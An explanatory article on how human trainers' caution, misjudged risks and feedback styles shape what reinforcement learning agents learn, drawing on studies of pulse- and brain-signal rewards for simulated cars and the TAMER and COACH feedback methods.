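# How human trainers' risk aversion shapes the agents they teach

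## How a trainer's caution can enter what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Over many attempts, it learns to collect as much reward as it can. For a board game, designers can define the reward in advance, such as a point for each win. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that this is much harder for a household robot or a car in a busy city. People therefore often give the agent feedback themselves. They praise or scold it, show it how to do the job, stop it, or pick the better of two attempts. A trainer is any person whose feedback changes what an agent learns.

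Trainers' fears can affect the feedback they give. Someone who winces whenever a robot rolls past a staircase may teach it to avoid staircases, including ones it could have passed without trouble. This is inherited caution, meaning avoidance that comes from the trainer's feedback and not from the reward of the task. Such caution is sometimes what a trainer is there to provide, but sometimes it only makes the agent worse at its job. The two cases can look the same from the outside, with identical feedback from the trainer.

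### States, actions and expected return

Suppose a robot has to cross a hillside divided into squares. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are the moves it can make from there. Each move leads to a new state, which depends partly on chance because the robot may slip. The robot also receives a reward after each move, for example, −1 for every step and a large negative number for a fall. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

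Adding up the rewards of one whole attempt gives the return of that attempt. Because chance plays a part, the same policy earns different returns on different days. The usual aim is therefore to maximise the expected return, the average over all the ways things might go:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The arithmetic below assumes γ = 1, so every step counts the same. Two related quantities matter once a person joins in. The action value is the return the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action is its action value minus what the agent would earn on average from that state.

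An agent usually starts with no knowledge of the task, so it tries things more or less at random. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this wastes time and can end in damage or injury. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, explain that a robot learning only from its own trials cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. A human trainer is one way to achieve safe exploration, which means learning about an environment without causing serious harm. The trainer's caution can serve as a safety prior, a starting assumption that protects the agent until evidence can correct it. Gu and colleagues add that existing methods often neglect the possibility that people give incorrect safety signals.

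### The channels a trainer can use

Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism of an action, given as a number or a signal. Praise makes the agent more likely to repeat the action, and criticism makes it less likely. Designers have disagreed about what the number represents. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the method TAMER treats it as a sample of the best achievable action value, while the later COACH treats it as a sample of the advantage, so praise means that the action was better than the agent's current behaviour.

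In a demonstration, the trainer performs the task herself. The agent then either copies her actions or infers a reward that would explain them and pursues that reward. The second method is called inverse reinforcement learning.

An intervention is when a supervisor blocks the agent, stops it or takes over from it. It changes which states the agent encounters, and if the designers attach a penalty to it, the agent also learns to avoid whatever led up to it.

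Comparing attempts is less demanding for the trainer, who watches two and says which she prefers. Engineers use her answers to train a reward model, which predicts the rating or preference a person would give. They then train the agent to get high scores from that model.

A trainer can give feedback through bodily signals, such as a racing pulse, without deciding to. Engineers convert the readings into reward, and the agent learns to avoid what tends to come before a spike. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which classifies types of feedback, suggests the word "reactions" for implicit feedback on behaviour that a person has observed.

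Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula for many kinds of feedback by treating each piece as a choice among options, some of them unstated. A person who switches a robot off when she could have left it alone has in effect preferred what it had done so far, followed by standing still, to what it was about to do. Likewise, a trainer who punishes a robot ranks what it did below what she expected of it. The probability that she picks an option is proportional to exp(β × r), where r is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. A low β can account for random mistakes, but not for a trainer who consistently misjudges the odds in the same direction.

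### Attitudes to risk

A risk-neutral chooser ranks options by expected value alone. Most reinforcement learning works this way. The drawback is that two decisions can have the same average but drastically different outcomes, as Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Expectations*. A risk-averse chooser accepts a lower expected value in exchange for less uncertainty or a milder worst case.

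García and Fernández reproduce a small example with two policies. Leaving aside a small later reward that both earn, one has an expected return of 311 but can return as little as 44, and the other always returns 310. A risk-neutral chooser takes the first, while one who looks only at the worst case takes the second, which seems reasonable when it加 means giving up a single point of expected return. The same rule becomes unreasonable when avoiding the worst case means giving up much more, because it ignores how unlikely that case is. When the researcher Chris Gaskett tried a learning method built on this rule in a simulated world with a cliff and an element of chance, the method showed what García and Fernández call "extreme pessimism".

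Human attitudes to risk also include loss aversion and probability weighting. Loss aversion is the tendency for losses to "loom larger than gains", as Tversky and Kahneman (1992) put it in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Probability weighting is the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, notes that inflating small chances makes lottery tickets more attractive and rare accidents more frightening. Tversky and Kahneman also report that people often accept a substantial chance of a larger loss to avoid a sure smaller one. So a trainer who steers a robot away from a rare fall might also push it into a bad gamble to avoid a certain loss.

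### The cliff and the detour

Suppose the robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short one runs along a cliff and takes 12 steps, while the detour crosses a field and takes 15. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The cliff route has a 1% chance of a fall, which adds a penalty of 100. For simplicity, a robot that falls still receives the penalty for all 12 steps.

Short route: −12 − (0.01 × 100) = −13

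Detour: −15

The short route is better by an average of 2 points a run. Over a thousand runs, the robot would fall about ten times, losing 1,000 points, but it would save 3,000 points by taking 3,000 fewer steps.

Suppose the robot's trainer treats the 1% chance of a fall as if it were 4%. To her, the short route is worth −12 − (0.04 × 100) = −16, one point worse than the detour. She can pass this caution on through any training channel, whether by scolding the robot when it turns towards the cliff, driving it through the field herself, grabbing the controls, or preferring the film of the longer walk. If the robot learns from her heart monitor, she can pass it on without doing anything deliberately. The robot then learns to take the detour, which earns −15, although the short route would earn −13 on average.

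She did not have to be very frightened for this to happen. The two routes break even at a 3% chance of a fall, so anyone who slightly more than triples the true figure will teach the detour. The error in her valuation is 3 points and the robot loses 2. In a single choice like this one the loss can never exceed the error, because a small error leaves the better route on top. Where decisions follow one another, losses can pile up. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, prove for a simple class of problems that a misjudgement of size δ about one action costs the trained policy at most δ/(1 − γ), which with γ = 0.9 means up to ten times the misjudgement. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

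The mistake also tends to last, because a robot that always takes the detour gathers no evidence about the cliff. Even if it walked along the cliff fifty times, with a 1% risk of falling each time, it would have a 61% chance of never falling, so its own experience would be slow to show whether the risk was 1% or something worse. This is a reason to want a knowledgeable trainer, but it also means that an ignorant trainer's mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time.

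### Four trainers, one signal

A trainer who inflates the odds would value the short route at exactly −16, but so would three other kinds of trainer, and all four would teach the agent the same thing.

| Source of the caution | How the trainer arrives at −16 | What follows from obeying her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misjudged chance: she acts on 4% where the truth is 1% | −12 − (0.04 × 100) | The robot loses 2 points a run |
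| Better information: the designers assumed 1%, and she knows that it is 4% | −12 − (0.04 × 100) | The robot gains 1 point a run |
| Different values: the chance is 1%, but to her a fall costs 400 | −12 − (0.01 × 400) | A loss of 2 by the designers' reward, a gain of 1 by hers |
| Dislike of bad outcomes: she accepts both the 1% and the 100 | (32/33 × −13) + (1/33 × −112) | The average drops by 2, and the worst case improves from −112 to −15 |

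The trainer with better information may have noticed that the path crumbles after rain. If she is right, a thousand trips along the cliff would lead to forty falls, a penalty equal to 4,000 steps, while going through the field would add only 3,000 steps, so it would be a mistake to overrule her for being timid.

The trainer with different values may know that there is a greenhouse at the foot of the cliff, which nobody included in the reward. Whether the robot should obey her depends on whether the greenhouse ought to count, and we can't determine that by measuring the cliff.

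The trainer who dislikes bad outcomes has made no factual error. She scores a route by mixing its average result with its worst case, giving the worst case a weight of 1/33. She is like someone who buys insurance knowing that premiums exceed payouts on average. Her caution seems quite reasonable when the laboratory's only robot will cross once, but it is hard to defend when a robot will make the trip thousands of times, because its owner will then get very nearly the average result.

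Only some of this avoidance is distortion, meaning that it makes the agent worse by the standard its trainers would endorse if fully informed. The trainer who misjudges the chance would withdraw her advice if she saw the records, so her detour is a distortion. The trainer who knows about the crumbling path would have no reason to withdraw the advice. The other two might or might not withdraw theirs, but a researcher who only checks the score against the task reward will record a 2-point loss for both.

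### Why more feedback does not settle it

One might hope that the trainers would give themselves away over time, perhaps by how firmly they held to their choice. They would not. The standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring the detour depend only on the difference between the two values:

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−16 − (−15))) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73

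Each of the four would pick the detour about 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to a million answers from any one of them would score the detour one point higher. For the trainer who dislikes bad outcomes, the effect is identical to misjudging the odds, because putting a weight of 1/33 on the worst case is equivalent to raising the chance of a fall from 1% to 4%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that collecting more ratings of language models' answers does not remove a bias that many raters share. Random differences between raters average out, but a shared shift does not, for example when the work distresses many of them. The existence of such a shift is so far their hypothesis, which they have stated in a form that others can test.

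In general, a person's behaviour alone cannot reveal what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is how she turns wants into actions, well or badly. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, since some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. The trainer who teaches the detour might love falls and be consistently bad at causing them. People reject this explanation because of what they already assume about one another, not because of anything she did. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learning system needs such assumptions from outside, and that watching the person in more situations cannot replace them.

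In practice, designers always build in some assumption about the trainer's attitude to risk, and it determines which of the four trainers the agent treats as its own. They usually assume that people are risk-neutral, though people often are not, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, where they modelled ten people playing a simulated driving game. Their model matched the driving better than a risk-neutral one, especially where collisions were possible.

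Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how an agent can mistake a trainer's false belief for a goal if it wrongly assumes that the trainer understands the environment. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so she prefers the path that heads left. An agent that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes that she knows this too, infers that she values something at the left edge.

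The same happens on the cliff. An agent that knows the true chance of falling is 1%, and assumes the trainer knows it too, can explain her preference only by concluding that a fall is as bad as 400 extra steps. It will then apply that figure to other risks. To avoid a 50% chance of falling, it would walk up to 200 extra steps, while the trainer, who judges even chances well enough, would walk only 50.

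It is difficult to measure how much harm such misreadings do in general by studying real people, because researchers can't assign a person a bias or look up her true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore used simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They represented misjudged chances by changing the probabilities that the simulated person plans with, and loss aversion by changing the rewards she feels. When the robot treated a systematically biased person as merely careless, its estimate of her wishes was sometimes worse than if it had ignored her and kept its initial guess. When it had the right model of the bias, most of the biases made her wishes easier to infer than those of a perfectly rational person, but the bias that included loss aversion did not.

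Extra information can separate some of the four. Asking how many steps each would walk to avoid a certain fall picks out the trainer who considers a fall as bad as 400 steps, who will walk 400 while the others will walk 100. If the chance of a fall drops to one in a thousand, the trainer who dislikes the worst case will still walk three extra steps, because the worst case is as bad as before. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, prove that enough questions of this kind will identify a person's attitude to risk if the questioner can design the situations, the true attitude is on a finite list of candidates, and the person always answers in line with it. The method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) first estimates how a person believes her actions work and then infers what she wants. In a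 simulated grid, it recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations on which the standard approach had failed.

Questioning trainers, however, can't show whether they have misjudged the chance of a fall or have better information about it. Trainers in either position may sincerely believe the chance is 4%, so they will give the same answers. Telling the two cases apart requires counting actual falls from the cliff.

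### Whether fear reaches the feedback at all

How easily a trainer's caution reaches the agent depends on the kind of feedback she gives. Suppose she compares two finished runs, one along the cliff without a fall and one through the field. If she judges only what she sees, she will prefer the cliff run, which cost 12, to the field run, which cost 15, however likely she thinks a fall was. Her fear affects her choice only if she also considers what might have happened. A trainer's caution can affect demonstrations more easily. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that mistaken beliefs about how the world responds should be expected to affect demonstrations, because a demonstrator has to plan a path through that world.

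Judging outcomes alone also has a drawback. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a risky action that is equally likely to lead to a win or to a loss of 10. People will rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss whether the win is worth 5 or 15, but the risk is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. However many of these rankings people give, the agent can't learn from them whether to take the risk.

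Dandekar and colleagues tested which way people judge, using a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, each with a faster drive and a more careful one. The final analysis included 138 of the 259 participants and used only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured the careful clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

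So people do look past the clip in front of them, at least a little. The study covers only how a person's expectations affect her feedback, since no agent learned from these answers. It also leaves open whether the crash informed viewers about a clumsy car or simply frightened them. Dandekar and colleagues favour the first reading and support it with the participants' written comments on the car's abilities. They also say that showing trainers a video is honest briefing only if the video is representative of how the agent really behaves, and is otherwise manipulation. Here again, whether a trainer is better informed or has misjudged the chance of a crash depends on the agent's actual behaviour, not on anything in her head.

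For the later step, from feedback to performance, they used simulated trainers in a small grid with cliffs. Some agents always followed their own policy, and others acted at random part of the time. An agent that always followed its policy earned 7.92 on average when its trainer knew this, but only 1.71 when the trainer assumed it would act at random 30% of the time. Overconfidence also lowered earnings. An agent that acted at random half the time earned −7.36 with a trainer who knew this. With a trainer who believed it always followed its policy, it earned −8.45, because it learned to walk close to the edge and often fell. However, agents that acted at random 10% of the time did better with a trainer who assumed no randomness than with one who knew the true rate.

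In that grid, the experimenters knew how clumsy each agent was, so they could tell which trainers were too careful. Feedback from a real trainer doesn't come with that knowledge. To judge an agent that has learned to keep its distance, an evaluator has to find out which signal conveyed the caution, what the agent learned from it, how dangerous the avoided thing was, and whether the trainer would still have wanted the detour knowing the actual danger.

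## A simulated car rewarded for keeping a driver's pulse calm

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) built a reward from drivers' involuntary bodily reactions. They recorded the pulses of people steering a simulated car through a maze, and taught a neural network to predict the pulse from what the driver could see. They then trained a self-driving car with a reward based partly on how calm the network predicted a driver would be.

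A car that learns only from its crashes has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused each one. A driver's body reacts before a crash, and it also reacts to danger when no crash follows. Her pulse can therefore reflect her judgement of what might have gone wrong, which is easy to lose when a trainer compares finished runs.

### From a fingertip to a reward

When a person feels threatened, the "fight or flight" response speeds up the heart and moves blood away from the hands and feet, towards the vital organs and working muscles. An optical sensor on a finger can detect this by measuring how much the blood volume under the skin rises with each heartbeat. Under stress the rise gets smaller and the recorded wave narrows. In one recording, a driver turned sharply to avoid an obstacle and hit a wall. The wave was narrow for about 15 seconds around the crash, starting before the car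 hit the wall.

Four licensed drivers, two men and two women, each spent about 20 minutes looking for the exit of a maze of walls and ramps. McDuff and Kapoor paired each camera frame with the size of the driver's pulse, scaled from 0 (the weakest in the recording) to 1 (the strongest), and trained a network to predict this number from the image. The network gave low values to frames near walls and in tight turns, even when no crash followed. After this training, the car could learn without anyone wearing a sensor.

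Every recording runs from 0 to 1, so a mildly uneasy driver and a terrified one produce the same range of numbers. The network can learn which situations worried a driver most but not how worried she was overall, and the engineers decide how much the worry counts in the car's reward.

### Mixing calm with the task

They do this with a weight, L, between 0 and 1:

New reward = L × task reward + (1 − L) × predicted calm

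The car had three tasks. The task reward was the car's speed in the first and its straight-line distance from the start in the second. In the third, the car received 10 points for reaching a goal and nothing along the way. In every task, a crash ended the attempt and gave a task reward of −10. The results are averages over ten training runs.

With L = 1 the car ignored the pulse and learned slowly, while with L = 0 it ignored the task, barely moved and stayed safe. Intermediate values such as 0.25 best combined fast learning with good performance, although the best value varied by task.

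A hypothetical example shows how the weight changes the car's behaviour. Suppose driving fast through a narrow passage earns a task reward of 2 per step and has a predicted calm of 0.4, while driving slowly in the open earns no task reward and has a predicted calm of 0.9.

| Weight | Fast through the passage | Creeping in the open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| L = 0.25 | (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 0.4) = 0.8 | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 |
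| L = 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The car chooses the passage whenever L is above 0.2. If the designers measured speed in units half the size, the task reward would double to 4 and the threshold would fall to about 0.11. So L = 0.25 does not mean that fear has three times the influence of the task, and the same value can't be applied to another car without checking the units.

The car with L = 0 still had a reason to avoid crashes, even though the formula multiplies the task reward, including the crash penalty, by zero. Predicted calm is never negative, so the car's total reward grows with each step until it crashes. A flat bonus for every step without a crash would also encourage the car to survive, so some of its caution may have had nothing to do with the driver's fear.

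McDuff and Kapoor did not test a flat bonus, but they ran a comparison that goes some way towards ruling this explanation out. They replaced predicted calm with a reward that depended only on the car's distance from the wall:

1 − exp(−distance)

This reward is also never negative, and it grows as the car moves away from the wall. On the speed task with L = 0.25, the car trained on the pulse reward earned more task reward and went longer before crashing than the car trained on this distance reward. The researchers suggest that the network had learned about more than distance, such as the danger of turning at high speed.

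However, they tried only one distance formula, and its reward levels off quickly. If the distance is in metres, the reward is already 0.95 at 3 metres, so the car gains almost nothing by moving further away. A better formula might have closed the gap. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), agents trained with brain signals did about as well as agents with a detailed hand-designed reward.

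### Letting the fear term fade

In a further experiment, the weight changed as the car learned:

L = 1 − 1/N

Here N is the number of the current attempt. Predicted calm makes up the whole reward in the first attempt, but has half the weight in the second and a hundredth in the hundredth. Over the first hundred attempts, its weights add up to about five, the same total as five attempts rewarded for calm alone.

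On the speed task, this car went longer before crashing than the one with L fixed at 0.25. McDuff and Kapoor explain that it was learning to be safe at the start, when it knew least about driving. For the same reason, other designers use other methods to relax early human guidance gradually.

Their explanation is incomplete, because the fading car had more weight on calm than the fixed car only during the first attempt. In the second attempt, the fading car's weight was 50% and the fixed car's was 75%, and the gap widened after that. The fading car's crash penalty was also growing. If the formula applied to that penalty as written, the penalty stayed at 2.5 points for the fixed car and rose towards 10 for the fading car.

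The larger penalty can't be the whole explanation either, because the car with L = 1 had the full penalty from the start and crashed sooner than the car with L = 0.25. After a few dozen attempts, the fading car had almost the same reward as the L = 1 car, so its advantage over that car probably came from the early attempts. This is the study's best evidence that fear is a useful early guide, though it comes from one task and one schedule. Fading out the distance reward in the same way would have shown whether the early guide had to be fear.

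The evidence that fear makes a poor final goal is more limited. The L = 0 car shows that fear is a poor goal on its own. But the car with L fixed at 0.25 kept its fear term throughout training and still learned the task well, so a permanent fear term need not do harm when the task reward is strong enough to balance it.

### One driver's nerves

The main results use a network trained on a single driver, a 31-year-old man who said the task stressed him "a lot". His pulse was also the hardest to predict among the four drivers. The typical prediction error on new frames was 0.189 for him, compared with 0.100 to 0.116 for the others.

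For this driver, random guessing had an error of 0.339, which is an easy score to beat. If the guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their own scatter accounts for 1/12 of the squared error. Removing it leaves the error of someone who answers 0.5 every time:

√(0.339² − 1/12) ≈ 0.18

On that assumption, predicting the same value for every frame would have been slightly more accurate than using the network. The network could still have been useful to the car, because it might rank situations correctly while predicting the wrong values. The sample frames that McDuff and Kapoor show, sorted by predicted pulse, fit this explanation.

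They also report similar results with the other drivers' networks, although two of those drivers found the task only "a little" stressful. This makes it less likely that the main result was a quirk of one man's pulse. The results show no sign that a more frightened driver produces a more timid car, but the study was a poor test of that because the scaling had already removed differences in the overall strength of the drivers' reactions. The study tests how a bodily signal affects an agent's behaviour, which is a separate question from whether the agent takes on its trainer's attitude to risk.

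The drivers also knew that a simulated crash could not hurt them. On a real road their pulses might have reacted more strongly, or to different things.

A deeper problem is that arousal can occur without danger. McDuff and Kapoor say only that the predicted pulse indicates situations that tend to go with high arousal. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) write in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* that skin conductance, heart activity and pupil size respond in similar ways to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. A tight turn in the maze might therefore narrow a driver's pulse because it is difficult, even if it is safe.

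Van Elburg and colleagues put 32 people in a moving simulator as passengers of an automated car. Partway through, they falsely told the passengers that the car might now hit a pedestrian. The runs were the same as before, but one passenger experienced a run as more aggressive than the identical earlier one. A reward based on how that passenger felt would have penalised the car for what the experimenters said.

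Facial expressions were no better a guide. Of the 24 passengers whose faces the software could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event, and eight of the other nine looked happy. A network trained on both skin conductance and the car's motion predicted the passengers' own reports of risk well, which suggests that a bodily signal is more useful to designers when combined with data on what the car was doing.

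### Brain signals in place of the pulse

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) is the closest recent test of the weighting. Kim, Shin and Jang trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles, using electrical signals that the brain produces when a person sees a mistake. The signals came from existing recordings of twelve people watching a robot, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm itself. A larger weight made the brain signal count for more alongside the task reward.

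| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

As with the car, an intermediate weight worked best. The arm trained with the highest weight had the fewest collisions but the fewest successes, and Kim and colleagues describe its movements as "overly cautious". They also suggest that a high weight amplifies errors in reading the brain signal. The success rates had standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, so the peak at a weight of 0.3 is weak evidence that this weight is the best.

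Too much fear can hold an agent back even without a human signal. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent on a simulated pavement an artificial fear reward. When they changed the threshold at which the fear switched on, the agent behaved in ways they compare to anxiety disorders.

A fear-like term can stay at full strength throughout training if the rest of the reward discourages standing still. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a driving simulator. Like McDuff and Kapoor, they trained a network to predict the human response from images of the road, and penalised a simulated car for entering scenes where the network predicted a strong response. The penalty's weight never changed, but the car also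 lost points for crashing and for going slower than 0.2 metres per second.

The simulated car's score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with avoiding collisions. In a test where the vehicle in front braked suddenly, the simulated car scored 79 on average, compared with 16 for a car trained with a standard method and 66 for one trained on people's comparisons of video clips. In a left-turn test, the scores were 57, 45 and 49, respectively. Each average came from five training runs, and the scores in the braking test varied widely.

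It is less clear what the brain signal measured. The signal was stronger when people had to brake themselves than when a computer braked for them, though the vehicle in front braked suddenly in both cases. Zhuang and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of mental effort, so their car may have learned to avoid demanding situations as much as dangerous ones.

Another way to keep fear from dominating a car's behavior is to set a limit on it. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate "fear" from the car's own predictions, combining the expected chance of a safety violation with the uncertainty of the forecast. The car then tries to maximize task reward while keeping its average fear below the limit. Once below the limit, it has no reason to give up task reward for even less fear, whereas a car rewarded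 for calm can always earn a little more by being more careful.

None of these studies repeats the 1/N schedule, but one is relevant to its timing. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings of blood flow in the brains of 21 people who watched or steered a simulated robot arm. The signal helped most when they introduced it at the start of training, somewhat when they waited until the arm was succeeding 20% of the time, and not at all when they waited longer. However, the signal indicated how well the arm was performing, not how frightened anyone was. It also worked best when they used it to adjust the arm's estimates of action values, and did little when they added it to the reward, which is how McDuff and Kapoor had used the pulse.

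Human fear can even make an agent less timid. In *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to watch a simulated car and press a button whenever they felt at risk. They used the button presses to train a program that detects felt risk from blood flow in the brain. Whenever the program detected it during the car's training, a cautious driving program took control and the car learned to imitate it. This helped the car learn faster and take fewer risks while exploring.

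A comparison car trained without the human signals became too cautious, often braking suddenly when a pedestrian was still far ahead. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the short training, only 30 episodes, which did not give the car time to discover anything better. *Brain-in-the-Loop Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Decision-Making* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with 20 people, in which the human signals helped a car stay cautious and avoid collisions where the danger was continuous. An evaluator can't assume that a timid agent had a frightened trainer, because the car that braked too early for pedestrians had no human trainer.

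## A virtual dog praised for taking the long way round

Even a human trainer with no fear of risk can teach an agent a needless detour if she praises it for being better than what the agent was doing before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people give praise this way.

The researchers hired people online to train a virtual dog on a grid. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every move, the trainer set a slider that ranged from punishments, such as scolding or a mild electric shock, to rewards, such as praise or treats. The researchers recorded the setting as a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

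Trainers were told that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green cells. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

Each trainer then watched three runs. In the first two, the dog was consistently bad, alright or good, depending on the trainer's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared ratings of the first step of that run, which was the same for everyone.

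| The dog's first two runs | Mean rating of the step | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step earned mild praise when the dog had been bad and criticism when it had been alright or good. Feedback in the bad group differed significantly from feedback in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Trainers within a group also disagreed. In the bad group, the median was 24 but the mean was only 9.8, so some trainers must have criticised the step.

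MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because how people rate an action depends on the learner's current behavior. Fear doesn't explain the ratings here. The instructions forbade the green cells, so the trainers had no danger to judge, and the shortest permitted route was as safe as the detour. The experiment shows how people reward a safe detour, but it doesn't test whether fear makes them prefer one. No agent learned from the ratings, because the researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance. Whether early praise does lasting harm depends on how an agent uses it.

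### Two ways to learn from the same praise

Knox and Stone (2014) describe TAMER, a method of learning from ratings, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. TAMER spreads each rating over the agent's last few actions, because people take a moment to react, and trains a model to predict the rating a person would give to each action in each state. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted rating, without considering future ratings.

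MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, for trainers whose ratings depend on the agent's current behaviour. It uses each rating to adjust the policy directly:

Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) × f / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, α sets the size of the adjustment, and f is the trainer's rating. The term ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s. A negative rating, meaning criticism, reverses that direction, and a rating of 0 leaves θ unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, compensates for the agent getting few ratings for actions it rarely takes.

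The method assumes that the rating measures the action's advantage, A = Q − V, where Q is the action value and V is the agent's usual return from that state. As the agent improves, V rises, so the same action earns a lower rating.

Take the robot from the cliff example, with its short route worth −13 and its detour worth −15. Suppose it starts out wandering along a third route worth −30. Treating each route as a single action, a trainer who knows these values and rates by advantage would give the following ratings:

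| The robot's usual route | Rating of wandering | Rating of the detour | Rating of the short route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wandering (V = −30) | 0 | +15 | +17 |
| Detour (V = −15) | −15 | 0 | +2 |
| Short route (V = −13) | −17 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the wandering robot discovers the detour first. With TAMER, it stores a rating of 15 for the detour and starts taking it regularly. When it later tries the short route, the trainer gives only +2, because she now compares it with the detour. Since 2 is lower than 15, the robot goes back to the detour, even though the trainer's +2 meant that the short route was better.

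This mistake need not be permanent. TAMER gives recent ratings more weight, because a trainer's standards are likely to change. If each new rating closed a fifth of the gap between the stored value and the rating, ten ratings of 0 would bring the detour's value from 15 to below 2. But a trainer gives a rating of 0 by doing nothing, and some versions of TAMER learn only when she gives feedback, so in those versions the detour's value would stay at 15.

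With COACH, the rating of +2 makes the robot more likely to take the short route again. As it takes that route more often, V rises towards −13 and the detour's rating falls towards −2, so the robot gives up the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues show that ratings of this kind lead COACH to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The robot still has to try the short route at some point, because a rating of 0 for the detour doesn't make it less likely to take the detour again.

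Criticism from real trainers may help drive either kind of agent off the detour. An alright dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet trainers gave it average feedback of −18.3. The formula correctly predicts that praise turns to criticism once the dog is no longer bad, but it does not explain why the criticism was so harsh. Perhaps the trainers had expected some improvement by the third run.

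COACH cannot correct a trainer who misjudges the danger. If she treats the 1% chance of a fall as 4%, she values the short route at −16. She would still rate it +14 when a wandering robot tried it, but −1 once the robot was used to the detour, so COACH would teach the robot to keep taking the detour. If she also warned the robot off the short route in advance, it might never learn that the short route was better. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, mention this risk for any advice that discourages an action before the agent has tried it.

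MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot, which one of the researchers trained to perform five behaviours. The robot learned all five with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that combined skills from earlier training.

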